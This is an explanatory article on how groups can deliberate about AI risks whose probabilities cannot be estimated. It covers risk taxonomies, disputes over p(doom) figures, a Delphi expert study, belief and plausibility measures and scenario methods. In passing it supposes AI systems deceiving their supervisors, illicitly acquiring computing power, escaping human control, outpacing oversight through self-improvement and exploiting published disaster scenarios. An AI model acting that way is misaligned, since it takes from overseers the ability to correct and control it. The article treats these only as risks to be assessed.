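# Structured public deliberation about AI risks when their probabilities cannot be estimated

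## Risk, uncertainty and what public deliberation is for

Structured public deliberation about AI risks is a family of methods that groups use to reason in an orderly way about harms from artificial intelligence (AI) when nobody can say with authority how likely those harms are. The groups often include ordinary residents as well as specialists. The methods come from futures studies, democratic theory and practice, and the branch of policy analysis that deals with poorly understood hazards. A group can use them without first agreeing on a probability. Some researchers publish probabilities of an AI catastrophe, while others hold that no defensible figure exists.

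Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the harms from AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Malicious use covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include accidents, such as an AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) doing damage before anyone can step in. They also include loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks are slow social harms, such as job losses or weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI tools.

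The evidence is much better for risks such as scams and cyberattacks, which leave victims and logs, than for harms that depend on what future systems can do. For those harms, Bengio and colleagues had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, two words that people often use interchangeably. He used "risk" for cases where someone knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody knows this distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. An insurer cannot predict which house will burn, but if it covers ten thousand similar houses, it knows roughly how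 many will and can set a premium. Statisticians call such a set of comparable past cases a reference class, and an AI catastrophe has no obvious one.

Knight observed that people facing a unique case think in numbers all the time. They express an opinion as a certain number of successes in a certain number of trials, then feel about it much as they would about any other probability. He thought that for a single isolated decision, it made no practical difference whether the uncertainty was measurable. Defenders of rough estimates, as well as their opponents, can therefore cite him in support.

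His list of remedies is more useful for thinking about catastrophes. People can group uncertain cases together, hand the uncertainty to specialists willing to bear it, such as entrepreneurs, spread a loss over many payers, predict better, control events, or shift towards less uncertain activities. Grouping and spreading work only if most people in the pool escape harm, and a global disaster leaves no unharmed majority to pay. Handing the uncertainty to entrepreneurs works if the losses fall on them. That leaves prediction, control and the choice of a safer line of development, and the last two are largely political matters.

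In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012), Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, extended Knight's two categories, risk and uncertainty, to four. Any risk calculation needs the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and Stirling asked how confident people are about each.

| | Confident about the outcomes | Not confident about the outcomes |
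|---|---|---|
| **Confident about the probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Not confident about the probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

A face-matching gate at an airport is an example of risk. It does the same task millions of times, staff can count the false matches, and last year's rate is a fair guide to next year's as long as the software and the travellers stay much the same.

Loss of control over an advanced AI system is a case of uncertainty because people can describe the outcome but have no series of past cases from which to estimate its frequency. Stirling claims that different people can reasonably assign it different subjective probabilities, and that no calculation can combine these into a single objective value.

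Ambiguity is disagreement about what the outcomes are or which of them matter. Even perfect data may not resolve it, since in Stirling's account it persists after the events have happened. His example is genetically modified crops, where opponents and supporters disagree less about the odds of an agreed harm than about whether harm means damage to health, to ecosystems, to small farmers or to control over seed patents. The AI counterpart might be companion chatbots, which according to Bengio and colleagues have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness. Even if researchers measured that share exactly, parents, users and regulators would still disagree about whether a person's attachment to a chatbot is an injury, a comfort or a private matter.

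*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which each expert sees the others' anonymous answers before answering again. Its 272 participants judged how severe various AI risks are and who should take responsibility for them. One question that remained open even among these experts was whether the companies that supply AI infrastructure should answer for harms that arise when many AI agents interact. In the paper's interpretation, the answer depends on how one weighs near causes against distant ones and where liability should sit in a supply chain, and more data would not settle it.

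Ignorance is the condition in which nobody has identified the outcome as a possibility. We can identify examples only in hindsight. Manufacturers once thought chlorofluorocarbons were safe, and nobody formally assessing the risks of a refrigerator considered the ozone layer. In AI, ignorance arises whenever a newly trained model turns out to have an ability its developers did not plan. Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and a developer cannot test for harm from an ability it does not know about.

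These four words describe what people know, or think they know, and two competent experts can classify the same hazard differently. It is tempting to treat every hazard as the first kind. Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* gives the example of nuclear power, where safety models suggested that a given reactor would have a large release of radioactivity less than once in 1,000,000 years. After Chernobyl and three meltdowns at Fukushima, the observed rate was more than once in 4,000 reactor-years. With about 400 reactors running, the modelled rate implies one such accident somewhere every 2,500 years, and the observed rate implies one every ten years. The observed rate is crude, as Stirling says, but even counting Fukushima as one accident would only halve it, leaving it more than a hundred times the modelled rate. The example shows that confident estimates can be badly wrong,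 but also that people can discover the error by comparing them with a better number.

Policy analysts use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes, on a model of how those outcomes come about, or on how to value them. The term covers what Stirling calls uncertainty and much of what he calls ambiguity, and it clearly applies to the worst AI risks.

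### The evidence dilemma

Governments that lack evidence about a risk face what the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the harm at all. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues added that premature measures may themselves do harm and that ineffective ones may become entrenched.

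The dilemma is worse the more suddenly the danger arrives. The 2025 edition said that if capabilities leap suddenly, waiting could make any remedy impossible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work), assumes instead that progress does not usually come in large jumps so long as the inputs grow steadily, although the overall pace may accelerate. If that is right, some warning should come before the worst harms, and the paper does put off work on certain risks until there is more evidence. Yet it too rejects waiting to observe a problem before mitigating it where the harm would be severe, while granting that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire.

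Some of the missing evidence will not appear by itself, because companies hold much of the relevant information. Rules on transparency and accountability are one way of getting it, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that postponing them because the case for them is not yet "evidence-based" is counterproductive. The paper also shows that the people who want evidence first are a mixed group. Some see little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics and technology, applied the same standard to discrimination by AI systems and found too little evidence to warrant action. Demanding proof first can therefore delay measures against present harms as well as speculative ones.

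Better evidence would narrow the dilemma, but it would not settle which mistake is worse. A needless rule deprives people of benefits, while a late rule leaves other people unsafe. Those who will live with the result should decide how much benefit to give up for safety, and public deliberation exists to answer questions of this kind.

### What deliberation is, and the case for it

The OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox*, a guide from an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines deliberation as weighing evidence and considering a wide range of perspectives in search of common ground. Deliberation in this sense differs from debate, bargaining, dialogue and polling. In a debate, each side tries to persuade and to win. In bargaining, the parties trade concessions, so the result reflects what each could withhold. Dialogue aims at mutual understanding and need not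 end in a decision. A poll collects opinions from people who may never have thought about the subject and need not listen to anyone before answering.

Chwalisz set a demanding working test for public deliberation in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), a comparative study for the OECD. She required accurate and relevant information, diverse perspectives, and shared criteria that participants apply to trade-offs to reach a group decision. Because this takes time, she counted only processes with at least one full day of face-to-face meetings, and recommended four days. She found 289 cases that met her conditions. The OECD's *Promoting Deliberative Democracy in the Basque Country in Spain* later reported almost 800 in the organisation's database. Most of these are mini-publics, groups of residents chosen by lot to learn about an issue, discuss it and report.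 Citizens' assemblies are the best-known kind.

One reason to hold public deliberation about AI risks is to gather knowledge. Stirling points out that people outside formal risk assessment were the first to notice early warnings about ozone depletion, mad cow disease and related brain diseases, and hormone-disrupting chemicals. A wider group asks about conditions of use that specialists take for granted. The OECD goes further, making the strong claim that a group's diversity matters more than its average ability for developing successful ideas. But this gives no reason to think that forty residents can judge whether a particular training method will make a model safe. They can describe how a system behaves in a benefits office or a classroom, and identify harms nobody has asked about.

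Deliberation can also settle what is acceptable, and the argument for using it this way does not depend on residents knowing anything that experts do not. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) sets out a statistical scheme for certifying AI systems based on δ, the failure rate that society accepts for a given use. Engineers can test whether a system stays below δ, but they cannot derive δ from the training data or the system's behaviour, and under the proposed scheme the developer may not choose it. Someone outside has to set the value before the test can yield a pass or a fail. So even a textbook case of risk, with reliable figures throughout, requires a decision that cannot be settled by measurement. Under ambiguity there are many more such decisions. Stirling asks, for example, what expertise could rank an injury against an illness, or harm to people now alive against harm to later generations.

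Deliberation may not settle disagreements, however. Stirling doubts that any procedure can finally reconcile interests that really conflict, and he warns that a process designed to produce consensus can close down debate as effectively as a narrow risk assessment. He would rather a group mapped the alternative paths and stated the political implications of each. The OECD's definition, by contrast, includes a search for common ground. This difference matters in practice because an organiser must decide whether to ask a group for one recommendation or a set of reasoned options.

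The remaining reason for public deliberation is legitimacy. Chwalisz argues that people are more likely to trust a decision that ordinary people have informed than one that officials made behind closed doors, and that this support helps politicians make hard choices, especially when they are deadlocked. Her sample favours successful cases in one respect, because it includes only processes where the authorities had agreed beforehand to respond to the recommendations or act on them. She also cites the political scientist James Fishkin, who holds that political equality, mass participation and real deliberation are almost impossible to achieve together. A small representative sample provides equality and deliberation but not mass participation, so almost everyone the decision affects takes no part. Stirling warns that a sponsor may stage public engagement as public relations, merely to win acceptance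 for a technology it has already chosen.

Deliberation does not suit every problem. Chwalisz recommends it for dilemmas about values, complex trade-offs and issues that outlast an election cycle, and AI fits all three descriptions. She advises against it for urgent decisions, yes-or-no questions, matters that are nearly decided and national security, and parts of AI policy fall under each of these too. Security is not always excluded, however. In 2022 Germany's foreign ministry convened a citizens' assembly on the country's National Security Strategy, and its members drew up 121 policy goals.

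### Futures studies and the order of work

People cannot deliberate about outcomes that nobody has described. Futures studies describes them by examining possible, probable and preferred futures and the assumptions behind them. The field developed from several sources after the Second World War. The German political scientist Ossip Flechtheim had coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s. In the United States, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the military, developed the Delphi survey and wrote scenarios of nuclear war. In France, the philosopher Gaston Berger and the writer Bertrand de Jouvenel were more concerned with civic life. De Jouvenel argued that, strictly speaking, nobody can have knowledge of the future, because it contains no facts yet, and that citizens should examine several possible futures and argue about which they want. Researchers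 formed the World Futures Studies Federation in Paris in 1973. From the 1980s, critical researchers began to ask whose assumptions a picture of the future reflects. Their work led to causal layered analysis, which examines an issue at four levels, from headline to myth.

These methods can be combined with deliberation and the study of decisions in a sequence of steps. A group first identifies its members' assumptions about AI, because hidden assumptions will determine which futures seem worth discussing. The group then describes several futures that differ in important ways and traces the consequences of each beyond the obvious first effects. Next, members deliberate about what they could and could not accept, and choose a policy, if necessary by a rule that requires no probabilities. Finally, they give the result and their reasons to the governments and companies with the power to act on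 it.

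## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

Some published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which researchers often call "p(doom)", are hundreds of times higher than others. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over several months in late 2022, AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting political events) estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The median specialist said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to distinguish from it on a graph. In a later study that paired AI sceptics with concerned forecasters, the sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and the concerned forecasters at 25%.

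A group deliberating about AI needs to know whether such figures carry information about AI or only about the people who gave them.

### The case against a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on these probabilities. The two Princeton computer scientists accept forecasting as an academic pursuit and its private use by companies, but they hold governments to a stricter standard because a state that limits people's freedom based on a probability owes them an explanation of it. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by past frequencies, theory or personal judgement, and all three fail for human extinction through AI.

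Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, and choosing one always involves some intuition. For car accidents the choice matters little, since the estimate might change by 20% from one set of records to another. It matters more for political events. Philip Tetlock, whose research introduced the term "superforecaster", points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, though he still thinks the method works for such events. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what most of the uncertainty is about.

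Theory can make up for a lack of past cases if someone understands the mechanism. Nobody has watched an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Scientists can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to destroy agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI catastrophes. Some researchers estimate how much computation an AI would need to match a human by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, which requires further assumptions about the brain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

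The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record is little evidence of accuracy on rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this flaw affects only one forecast in a hundred and changes the score on that forecast only slightly.

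With a floor, ε, of 0.01, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The better forecaster's average advantage under this score is of the order of ε², while the scores have a variance of about 0.1, so the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴. Under the Brier score, which is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the number grows as 1/ε⁶.

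These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, most of the noise would cancel out, and if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to tell the forecasters apart. But someone would have to find a thousand rare events similar enough to AI extinction that skill at forecasting them implied skill at forecasting AI extinction, which is the reference-class problem again.

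Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. A forecaster who says 0% and turns out wrong receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. One who cannot decide between 0.1% and 10% does best by reporting the average, about 5%, which is fifty times the lower figure. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons the estimates might be too low, because they hold that those who want to restrict others carry the burden of proof.

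A final worry is how people would use an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, because it prevents all future lives, even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of eternal reward is enough to justify belief in God.

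### Rival theories and missing possibilities

According to one argument, the forecasters might still disagree even if they were perfect reasoners with unlimited time. A probability is canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives about the same value from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because all parties accept the same mechanics, and each new observation narrows the estimate of the same quantity. By this argument, the chance of an AI catastrophe is non-canonical because the parties disagree about the causal model itself, so they have no shared parameter to measure.

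The argument rests on Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a person's odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival theory is true. Suppose one person thinks powerful AI systems will develop and pursue their own goals, and another thinks companies and regulators will correct each fault as it appears. Both expect next year to bring more capable systems, some accidents and no catastrophe. If that happens, the ratio is close to 1 and both barely change their odds. Some evidence may even make them disagree more. When an AI system finds thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, one person sees a weapon and the other sees a chance to repair the software.

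This goes too far if it means that today's evidence can never count. Theories about AI rest on claims about algorithms, economics and institutions, many of which can be tested now. The two people in the example should expect different results when researchers check whether AI systems deceive their supervisors. The argument applies only to the extent that rival theories make the same predictions about everything short of the disaster, which would have to be checked for each theory. People with rival theories can also address the problem by agreeing, before the evidence comes in, on an observable event that ought to precede a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing power, and on whether it should raise or lower both their estimates.

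*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) raises a different problem, that the list of possibilities may be incomplete. It discusses a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne with four layers of protection. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If neither happens, the systems may have goals that leave people unharmed. If they don't, people may detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires every layer to fail, so its probability is the product of four failure probabilities, each calculated assuming the earlier layers have failed.

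Grossi considers someone who knows nothing about the layers and treats each as equally likely to hold or fail. That person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends on how they divide up the possibilities.

| Assumption | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| Four layers, each with an even chance of holding | 6.25% |
| Half of the methods of oversight rely on AI that is itself safe | 9.4% |
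| A third rely on safe AI and another third on a research ban | 10.4% |
| Four layers plus one unknown layer | 3.1% |
| Four layers plus four unknown layers | 0.39% |

The highest figure is about 27 times the lowest, although every row rests on the same knowledge about AI. Grossi acknowledges that assigning equal probabilities in the absence of evidence is controversial, and a modeller with evidence about a layer would not use 50%. But no one can have evidence about the unknown layers. Even the people who develop a technology can fail to foresee its uses. The developers of the steam engine wanted to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first saw no reason to patent the laser.

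The layers may also affect each other. In one of Grossi's scenarios, an accident frightens governments into cutting off AI research. Development still continues slowly, mostly through AI systems improving themselves, and by the time a powerful one arrives, the methods for overseeing it are out of date. The attempted ban has weakened a later layer, which a simple list of layers does not show.

### The case for rough numbers

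Defenders of rough estimates point out that governments have to decide anyway, and that doing nothing is a decision. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the disaster's probability is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive has treated the probability as lower than that, even if no one mentioned a figure. Writing down the threshold lets other people challenge it. Judging whether a risk is above or below 0.2% is also easier than saying exactly what it is. A minister who decides on other grounds, such as fairness or a decision rule that needs no probabilities, should state them.

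Critics of these probability estimates face the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. A reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in that conclusion either. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether those policies should also do good if the risk is high.

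Words can mislead as badly as numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the remark shows how experts turn vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers turn back into vague impressions. But it also supports giving numbers, because if Khan had only said she was optimistic, nobody would have known she meant a chance of about one in seven.

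An explicit model can also help people identify what they disagree about. Off southern California, 27 oil and gas platforms were nearing the end of their working lives. The companies could remove them completely, or cut them off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as artificial reefs. Max Henrion, Brock Bernstein and Surya Swamy built a computer model that compared the options by cost, fish production, air pollution and other effects. They found that uncertainty about outcomes such as cost affected the preferred option less than disagreement about values, especially about how important it was to hold the companies strictly to their leases, and that nearly all the interested parties supported partial removal. The case shows that a model with uncertain inputs can separate a dispute about facts from one about values. It does not show that AI risks can be calculated, because engineers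 know far more about removing oil platforms than anyone knows about superintelligent AI.

### Breaking a risk into steps

Recent work on AI has tried to build models of this kind from smaller questions. Few people can say anything useful about the probability of "an AI catastrophe", but a security specialist may have a fair idea how often criminals attempt a certain attack and how many succeed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method for using such knowledge:

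1. Choose a set of representative scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every stage and the damage a successful attack does.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI adds, such as scores on a test of hacking skill.
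5. Ask experts how much a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the total, which gives a spread of possible losses.

In a simplified example with invented figures, fifty groups each attempt a three-stage attack four times a year. Their chances of passing the stages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.04, so 8 of the 200 attempts succeed. If each success causes a $5 million loss, the yearly loss is $40 million. If an AI system raises the chance of passing the last stage from 0.2 to 0.4, the yearly loss doubles. It doubles again if AI makes the attack easy enough that twice as many groups try it.

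Two experts who disagree about the total can look for the step they estimate differently. A regulator can compare the result with a fixed limit. In aviation, for example, the US authority requires that failures that would prevent safe flight occur less than once per billion flight hours. Observed losses can also show that the model is wrong and needs revision, for instance if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly losses stay flat.

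Murray and colleagues tested their method mostly on cyberattacks. They hope it will also work for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but they do not claim that it suits diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. They concede that data on damage traceable to AI are scarce, which makes the models hard to check. Grossi's objection applies here too, because the result of the multiplication depends on the list of scenarios and omits any attack nobody has thought of.

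### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, relied on judgement but asked about a much nearer future than 2100. The researchers recruited people from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The study covered 24 kinds of risk over the following five years, but experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 judges. From the second round on, the experts could read one another's reasons.

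For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The scale covered ten areas, including the environment, privacy and democratic norms. Two of them show how wide the levels are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
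| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion and above |

The experts did this twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

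| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

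Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, none fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment.

This scale counts a financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths as catastrophic, and also a total surveillance state, so the figures are not estimates of p(doom). The rows cannot be added, because one disaster could fall under several of them. The order of the five rows means little, since only 0.05 of a point separates the first from the last.

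The intervals in the table show only the uncertainty in the panel's average. The experts' individual estimates varied much more. Most expected harm around the "substantial" level, but they disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. The paper reports more disagreement about risks without a historical record, such as misalignment (AI acting against human goals), than about cybercrime. Among the experts who commented on misalignment, some thought a disaster was unlikely but could happen very fast, while others thought it was implausible with current designs.

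The averages may be too high. Many panel members were specialists in AI risk, some had volunteered, and each judged the risks closest to their own work. The researchers say such people often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for an event with about 800 million deaths rather than one million.

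The two scenarios are also vague. The researchers kept the descriptions short to avoid steering people, and accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why this is hard to avoid with AI. One can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, but there is no clear picture of AI development without any precautions, because making an AI system do what its users want is part of making it sell.

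A group can still use the study without taking its figures as exact. If the panel exaggerated tenfold, dangerous capabilities would have about a 2% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and the group could discuss whether it would accept that risk. The study doesn't rule out that the panel exaggerated a thousandfold, in which case the discussion would be different.

### Belief and plausibility

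An expert who says "25%" may have weighed a great deal of evidence or hardly any. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommends asking for the evidence on each side separately. The mathematics comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which treats ignorance as something different from chance. An expert divides a total weight of 1 into three parts: C for certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N for certainty that it will not, and I for ignorance. Then:

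- Belief = C
- Plausibility = 1 − N
- Probability = C / (C + N)

Suppose an expert assigns 0.1 to catastrophe and 0.3 to no catastrophe, and leaves 0.6 undecided. Belief is 0.1, plausibility is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. A colleague who assigns 0.25 to catastrophe and 0.75 to no catastrophe, leaving nothing undecided, arrives at the same probability, but the colleague's belief and plausibility are both 0.25. A government that hears only "25%" from both would not learn that the first expert thinks most of the relevant facts are still unknown.

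Lohn illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Only one face certainly has a star, so belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so plausibility is 4/6. One of the three faces already seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

The same calculation can show what a disagreement is about. The sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned forecasters at 25% could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics put 0.4995 on no catastrophe, the concerned group put only 0.0015 on it, and both left the rest to ignorance. They would then be disagreeing about the evidence for safety, and a group that wanted to make progress would ask about that first. Lohn does not claim that they think this, since nobody asked them the extra question.

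Combining estimates from several experts is harder. Suppose two independent experts assign 0.15 and 0.2 to catastrophe and the rest to safety. Their weights on catastrophe, safety and ignorance are then (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0). The combined weight is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for safety, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule divides the conflict between catastrophe and safety in proportion to their combined weights, so the belief and plausibility of catastrophe are both 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.32. If the experts had assigned the rest to ignorance instead of safety, belief would be 0.32 and plausibility 1. Neither rule is appropriate when the experts are judging the same evidence, and Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging for that case.

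Lohn admits that these variations are a serious weakness, and that experts are still assigning numbers to something unknowable. The probability formula is also flawed because it gives a probability of 1 when an expert has slight evidence for catastrophe and none against, say 0.01 and 0, however much is unknown. A deliberating group can ignore the formulas and still ask Lohn's two additional questions: how strong is the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it will not?

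### Separating the story from the price

Belief and plausibility help only with catastrophes that someone has already described. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) want to describe more of them. They worry about what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

Their model is a US government exercise on terrorism insurance, in which the government gave insurers a precise scenario. At 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta and scatters radioactive caesium, which a light wind carries about 10 kilometres to the northeast. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has ever taken place, but the scenario was detailed enough for them to make the estimate.

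Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar routine for AI:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who does what and which events lead to which.
2. It sends the account to underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, and they estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters watch for real incidents and update their estimates of those.
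4. The agency combines the figures into a new estimate of the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle starts again.

The writers and the underwriters work separately. Writers have to make the catastrophe vivid and coherent, which can make it seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who didn't help write the story are freer to call it far-fetched and give it a probability close to zero. The routine could therefore calm exaggerated fears as well as uncover neglected dangers.

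The expected yearly loss from a type of event is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average cost. Suppose an imagined disaster would happen once in fifty years and cost $50 billion, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. In the paper's model, an analyst who does no systematic speculation notices only a fraction π of such risks. If π is 0.3, the analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − 0.3) × $1 billion, or $700 million a year.

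That calculation assumes that the underwriters are right on average, but they would have little evidence about an AI disaster. The Atlanta exercise is a weaker precedent than it looks, because insurers mainly had to estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off. To price an AI catastrophe, underwriters would also have to estimate its frequency, and they would face the same obstacles as any other forecaster. Carpenter and colleagues add that the underwriters may be too anxious, that writers may keep inventing variations on familiar events, and that published stories could give ideas to criminals or to AI systems looking for something humans have not prepared for. They support the proposal with a mathematical model but have not tried it on AI.

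### Harms that people can already count

Some AI harms already have a record, including fraud with faked voices and images, breaches of privacy and discriminatory decisions, which affect people daily. The best figures are for cybercrime. Lohn considers intrusions common enough for ordinary statistics, and Murray and colleagues cite an analysis based on more than 12,000 real cases of AI-assisted attacks. The Delphi researchers first planned to call a loss above $10 billion catastrophic, but raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot test showed that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

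Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones because both obey the same physics. These cases don't support the same kind of extrapolation, because a loss of control over an AI system differs from credit-card fraud in more than scale. Even within cybercrime, the worst attacks may depend on unusual motives, new methods or failures that spread from one network to another, none of which ordinary thefts reveal. AI systems also change, so last year's rate may not hold for this year's systems. And attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new technique, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, which makes a quiet period less reassuring.

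The absence of a disaster is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on that risk. But the limit is high. If disasters strike at a constant rate, ten years without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three per decade. Ruling out a rate of one per century would take about 300 years without a disaster.

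Incident counts are most useful for estimating the early steps of a scenario, such as how many groups attack hospitals or power companies and how often they get in. People must still use judgement to assess what would happen after an unprecedented success and whether anyone could stop it.

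## Causal layered analysis, level by level

Two people who put very different odds on an AI catastrophe may also disagree about what kind of problem AI is. One may see a faulty product, and the other a few companies gaining too much power. Causal layered analysis is a method for bringing out such differences before a group chooses policies. The group examines an issue at four levels: the litany, or headline version of the problem; its social causes; the worldviews of the people involved; and the myths or metaphors that give those worldviews their emotional force. The group then works back up the levels, from a new metaphor to new institutions and new ways of measuring success.

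Sohail Inayatullah, a futures researcher at Tamkang University in Taiwan, invented causal layered analysis. *The Causal Layered Analysis (CLA) Reader* (Inayatullah, 2004) traces the invention to a 1993 workshop on Bangkok's traffic, but his practical guide *Causal Layered Analysis* (Inayatullah, 2019) dates it to the late 1980s.

### Where the method comes from

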